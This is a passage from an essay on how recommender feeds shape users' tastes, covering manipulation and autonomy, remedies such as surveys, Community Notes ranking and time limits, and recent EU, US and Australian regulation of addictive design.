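John Christman proposed another test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if he did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had he paid attention. Suppose the listener now learns how he got his taste. If the app was just playing what he skipped least, he probably won't mind. But if the company pushed slow electronic music because it paid lower royalties on those tracks, and told him the songs were "picked for you", he might well be angry, even while he goes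 on enjoying the music. Since 2020 Spotify has done something similar with Discovery Mode, in which labels accept a lower royalty in return for a better chance of recommendation, although Spotify has announced the programme publicly.

The version with the hidden royalties looks like manipulation, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined in 2019 as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The company hid its reason and relied on the listener's tendency to let the next song play. In the original version, nobody intended to give him a particular taste, so by this definition nobody manipulated him.

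Nobody intends the changes described in the argument about feedback loops, so they can't be manipulation in this sense, but a company could still be at fault for them. For example, a factory that unknowingly pollutes a river isn't poisoning anyone on purpose, but its managers are responsible if they keep polluting after they have measured the pollution.

The listener has the same taste in both versions and endorses it in both. The wrong in the second version is therefore in how the company treated him, and that gives him no reason to give up the music.

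### Family, school and language

The strongest objection to all this is that if forming someone's tastes without their consent were wrong, every upbringing would be wrong. Children don't choose their first language, their parents' religion or the songs they hear at home. A woman whose father played only jazz may love jazz for life, and few people would say he wronged her.

Critics of recommenders therefore need to explain how recommenders differ from other influences on people. Speed doesn't clearly set recommenders apart, since teenagers pick up slang in weeks and people can fall in love even faster, though faster change does leave parents and friends less time to notice and object. People also may not change as quickly as their feeds do. An app can reorder its feed in a second, but six months of altered rankings on three platforms barely changed users' feelings about the opposing political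 party.

Individual targeting isn't wrong in itself either. A piano teacher who chooses each exercise in response to the pupil's last mistake does it on a small scale, with the pupil's knowledge. Greene, Shmueli and Ray, in *Taking the Person Seriously*, describe newer forms of personalisation as adaptive control of a person's environment, and argue that they could reduce autonomy. The problem with targeting is that it makes influence harder for others to see. Brazilian viewers all watched the same novela, so they could discuss it and critics could review it, but nobody else sees the listener's recommendations.

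Concealment is a better candidate for what makes an influence wrong. The child learning to speak doesn't notice how her language is changing her, but nobody is hiding it from her. The company with the royalty deal withholds something that would change the listener's mind about its advice. By the same standard, a father who told his daughter that jazz was the only music in existence would be wronging her, however much she came to love it.

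A commercial aim matters little unless it conflicts with the interests of the person being influenced, since bookshops and piano teachers also need to make money. Most parents want their children to manage without them eventually, and a school expects its pupils to leave, but an app that earns money from attention earns more when people keep using it. A state school that teaches children to hate their neighbours does far more harm than a playlist, even though the school has no commercial aim.

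The app is easier to leave than a family, since the listener can cancel in a few minutes. Leaving is harder when friends are involved, as it was for the students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else did. Lanier's sixteen-year-old can no longer get away from her old persona by moving house. The listener can escape his inferred profile more easily by opening a new account, though he will still have the same taste.

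None of these differences separates all recommenders from all families and schools, so the objection succeeds against the claim that a recommender wrongs people simply by forming them without consent. A narrower complaint is still fair against companies that hide how they influence people and gain from results those people would reject if they knew. This complaint applies to the app with the secret royalty deal. It would also apply to the woman's video app if the company had kept secret a finding that she and others like her wished they watched fewer arguments.

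## Ways to weaken the feedback

If a company found that its users wished they watched fewer arguments, it could act at several points in the loop. It could collect better evidence of what users want, give the ranking model a different target, change what appears in the feed, or give users more control over their use.

### Asking people what they value

YouTube ranked videos mainly by clicks until 2012, when it began to count viewing time. The YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. Viewing time is also a form of engagement, so YouTube later added surveys asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. Meta similarly trained a model on survey answers for Facebook Reels, and reports that it raised the share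 of matches that viewers agreed with from 48.3% to 63.2%.

These predictions still come largely from behaviour, and they depend on who answers the survey. If satisfied viewers reply twice as often as dissatisfied ones, a video that half its viewers regret watching will seem to have pleased two-thirds of them.

The timing of the question also matters. A viewer who has just finished a clip may still be in the mood it put her in. If the app asks the next morning whether the session was worth the time, her answer should be closer to her considered view. But she would be judging perhaps forty clips at once, so the app would need many answers to work out which clips people regretted. Ranking by better answers can also have side effects, as when ranking tweets by stated preference mostly removed those from the other political side.

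### Rewarding something other than engagement

Analysts at Meta reported in 2022 that Facebook had tried sending some people far fewer notifications. Their visits to the app fell at first but recovered over the following year, and they were more satisfied. In a test lasting a few weeks, the change would have looked like a failure. However, long-term engagement is a different target from long-term satisfaction, because someone with a strong habit also comes back every day for a year. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, planning for long-term engagement led the recommender to change its users.

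Another possible target is approval from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, works this way. Its software infers from past ratings where each rater and each note stand on a common scale. Leaving out how generous each rater is, the model is roughly:

approval = *q* + *a* · *b*

Here *a* is the rater's position, *b* is the note's slant and *q* is the note's helpfulness once slant is removed. X publishes a note only if *q* is high enough. Suppose 90 of 100 raters are on the left (*a* = −1) and 10 are on the right (*a* = 1). If everyone on the left and nobody on the right approves of a note, it has 90% approval but a *q* of only 50%. If 80% of each side approves of a second note, its approval is lower than the first note's, at 80%, but its *q* is higher, also at 80%.

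In Twitter's early tests, people who saw a note were 20 to 40% less likely to agree with a potentially misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone. That is a good result for corrections, but ranking a whole feed is harder. In the six-month trial on three platforms, a set of changes that included replacing political posts with ones likely to interest both parties reduced polarization only slightly. Ranking posts by approval across political divides also wouldn't help the woman with the recipe, because Democrats and Republicans may be equally interested in arguments in car parks.

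Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated how much engagement a platform would lose by promoting credible news. The study used data from Reddit's largest politics community, where moving a post from second place to first increased its comments by 43.6%. Moehring combined this effect with a model of which posts each user would comment on. Ranking purely for engagement with credible publishers would reduce total engagement by 5.0%. A compromise between this and ranking for total engagement would reduce it by 2.0%, while raising the average user's share of engagement with credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points. Ending personalisation would reduce engagement about as much as the compromise, without meaningfully improving the news that users engaged with.

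These are estimates from a model, not the results of a live trial. They also count only comments, so they don't show whether people would come to prefer more credible news.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

The most direct remedy is to change what appears in the feed. But random recommendations get fewer clicks in the news model, and chronological feeds did not reduce polarization in the trials. Holdout groups measure the effect of recommendations, so they weaken the loop only if the company acts on the results.

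*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how such a change can backfire. One of China's largest short-video platforms worked with 28 celebrities, who recorded friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Users typically get about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed very little of what they saw.

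The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder.

| Outcome | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | 14.75% higher | 3.6 to 6.9% higher |
| Total use | 2.18% higher | 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks, then no detectable difference |
| Live-stream viewing | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

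Someone who used the app for the average 1.8 hours a day would have used it for just over two minutes more a day during the campaign. If the whole effect came from seeing a reminder video, then seeing one short video nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw it because of the boost.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, and that it adjusted based on their responses to the campaign. For the next eight weeks, games, anime and sports took up a larger share of treated users' feeds, and books, cars and news a smaller one. Categories that people tended to watch along with celebrity videos generally gained most. Users also watched more of what the platform recommended in almost every category, which suggests it had become better at choosing videos within each one.

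The increase in late-night use is well established, because the platform chose the groups at random, but the explanation is less certain. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose only from about 2.03% of recommendations to 2.04%, much less than games did. People staying up later could also have caused some of the change in the feed, since the platform ranks videos partly by time of day.

A week of late nights might also have started a habit. The researchers argue that a habit would have repeated old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos, but users could have formed a habit while the recommender also learned from that week's data. To separate the two effects, the platform could have kept the campaign week's data out of training for half of the treated users. The study also didn't measure sleep or whether people were glad to have watched more.

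Still, any remedy that people respond to produces new data for the recommender. Suppose a reminder persuades one viewer in ten to leave 20 minutes early, but the recommender uses this data to keep the other nine watching three minutes longer. Average viewing then rises by 0.7 minutes. A company can guard against this by excluding responses to the remedy from training and by continuing to measure use after the remedy ends.

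### Limits, breaks and buttons

Time limits seem to work better when they are hard to override. The strict limits that people chose in *Digital Addiction* cut their use by 16%. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but they could continue by entering a passcode. Internal documents made public in a 2024 lawsuit showed that average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

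An app called one sec makes people wait a few seconds before another app opens. In a 2023 study by Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 280 users gave up on opening the other app 36% of the time. By the sixth week they were trying to open it 37% less often than in the first, which suggests the habit had weakened. But these people had chosen to install one sec, so they might have cut down anyway.

A longer break can help a little. In a 2020 study, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations and they used Facebook less afterward, but they knew less about the news.

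Feed controls have performed poorly. Mozilla studied YouTube's buttons in 2022 using data from 22,722 volunteers. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports a similar complaint that TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos to someone who has pressed "Not interested". One press is little evidence beside thousands of logged views, so it has little effect unless engineers give it extra weight.

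### Recommenders that work towards a goal

Some recommenders guide people towards a goal over many steps, such as learning a subject or touring a city. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre, 2026) proposes designing them with control theory. The system estimates the user's current state, plans a series of recommendations to bring her closer to the goal, and shows her a ranked list. After she chooses, it updates its estimate and plans again.

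Suppose a woman wants to learn 600 more words of Spanish. Let *x* be the number of words she still has to learn and *u* the number in next week's lessons. A simplified planner that looks only one week ahead could choose *u* to minimise:

(*x* − *u*)² + *r* · *u*²

The first term penalises distance from the goal, and the second penalises overloading her. The best choice is *u* = *x*/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 4, she gets 120 words in the first week and 96 in the second, and after ten weeks she has about 64 left. If she skips a week, the planner starts again from where she is. This is negative feedback with a set point, which a feed that maximises engagement lacks. The woman with the recipe could also set a target of ten videos of arguments a week.

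The equations work equally well for a target the user did not choose. A school could set the vocabulary goal, an insurer could set a target weight, and a government could set a target opinion. Schaffter and colleagues want the user to keep her freedom to choose among recommendations, but if every recommendation leads to the same target, she can choose only how to reach it. She would also need to know the target and be able to change it, because someone who signs up to learn Spanish for a holiday may later decide she would rather read novels.

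### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders, though explaining them does not change the feedback. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that does not use profiling. This option can stop a person's past behaviour from shaping her feed, but only if she selects it, because profiling can remain the default. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to make this choice easier to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop resetting it when people reopened the apps.

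The act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create, a requirement that could apply to every part of the feedback loop. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach because features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

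A second preliminary finding, on 6 November, concerned the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and warns that this can be harmful when the subject is sadness or body image. TikTok disputes both findings, and neither is final. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover.

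In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) criticises the act for leaving regulators to prove a breach without first setting clear standards. Dittmer cites Amnesty International's finding that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in under an hour. This is good evidence of what TikTok recommends, but it doesn't measure how much harm the videos do.

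Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company can break these rules without intending the harm. But a feed that only predicts what people will tap on may not use a manipulative technique, and the Act does not list ordinary impulsiveness as a vulnerability.

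The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, is a proposal to replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add rules on addictive design. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and companies would have 12 months to comply once it entered into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. It could therefore protect people who spend time but no money on an app.

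*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a rule that would let users switch off features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. The second condition matters for feedback loops because their effects may be unintended. The features include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using an app on consecutive days. But a person who switched off autoplay could still have a feed trained on her impulsive taps.

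The Commission rejected the idea of turning such features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models and users' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, and compares the switches to cookie banners. Research on defaults supports the objection, since many people will probably never use the switch.

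A separate proposal, the KIDS Act, also contains rules on addictive design. The Commission's plans would bar children under 13 from using social media, according to *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026).

### American and Australian law

California passed a law in 2024 that bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines such a feed mainly as one that selects posts using information about the user or her device. The law therefore restricts the step that completes the feedback loop, while the off switch in the European proposal may not. New York passed a similar law the same year, but its restrictions depended on rules from the state's attorney general, who proposed them in September 2025.

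The industry group NetChoice challenged California's law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for now but blocked a rule that would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges.

The dispute is partly about whether a ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a platform can be expressing itself when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to show. The Court left open whether the First Amendment also protects feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that says its feed gives people what they click on may therefore have a weaker claim to free expression than one that promotes what it considers valuable. Users' right to receive speech is a separate issue, and a rule that only changes the order of posts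 interferes with it less than one that closes accounts.

American courts have also considered past harm. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube over a young user's addiction to social media, and both companies were appealing by July 2026 (Twin Cities News Talk, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The verdict concerned one person, so it is weak evidence about the average user, but the prospect of thousands of similar claims could give companies a reason to change their designs.

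*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Under the terms, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can change, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and the option of a feed that isn't personalised (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). The time limits restrict how long the feedback loop can run each day, but teenagers who keep the personalised feed will still be training it.

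About $5 billion of the money depends on the states persuading Meta's competitors to make similar commitments. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) reports knowing of no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals. The arrangement could still help with the product market trap, because a teenager misses less by logging off at midnight if her friends' apps close too.

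Australia has gone further by requiring platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026, the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. One child can have several accounts or open a new one, so this figure doesn't show how many children stopped using social media or whether they were better off.

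A child without an account has no long record for a recommender to learn from, but can still watch some videos while logged out. At 16 she can join the same feeds as everyone else. The law took effect across the whole country on one day, so researchers cannot compare regions that got it early with regions that got it late, as they did with Globo's signal in Brazil.

### Objections to intervening

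The case for an off switch doesn't require a diagnosis of addiction, since most participants in *Digital Addiction* chose to restrict themselves. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, makes a reasonable criticism of the word "addictive". It calls addictive design a made-up category, points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and argues that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television.

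Limits are harder to defend against the charge of paternalism when someone else sets them. Australia's rule applies to a 15-year-old who uses social media happily and in moderation, as well as to one who can't stop. An opt-in rule for autoplay would interfere much less, because anyone who likes autoplay could turn it on, and an app needs some default anyway. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred opting in, although people who respond to such consultations may not be typical.

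Losing personalisation also has real drawbacks. The listener who grew to love slow electronic music might never have found it in a chronological feed, and people with unusual tastes would probably lose most. Moehring's estimates suggest that, at least for news, a platform can do better by keeping personalisation and changing its target. Most of the laws instead offer a feed without profiling, or remove the user, and leave the personalised feed's target unchanged.

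There is little evidence that any of this makes people better off. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time, or about €30 per person in the EU. That total covers everything in the proposal, from subscription traps to autoplay, and the off switches' share will depend on how many people use them. Regulators could test whether the switches help by having platforms introduce them to randomly chosen users first, with the features off by default for half of them, and following both groups long enough to see how the recommender adapts.
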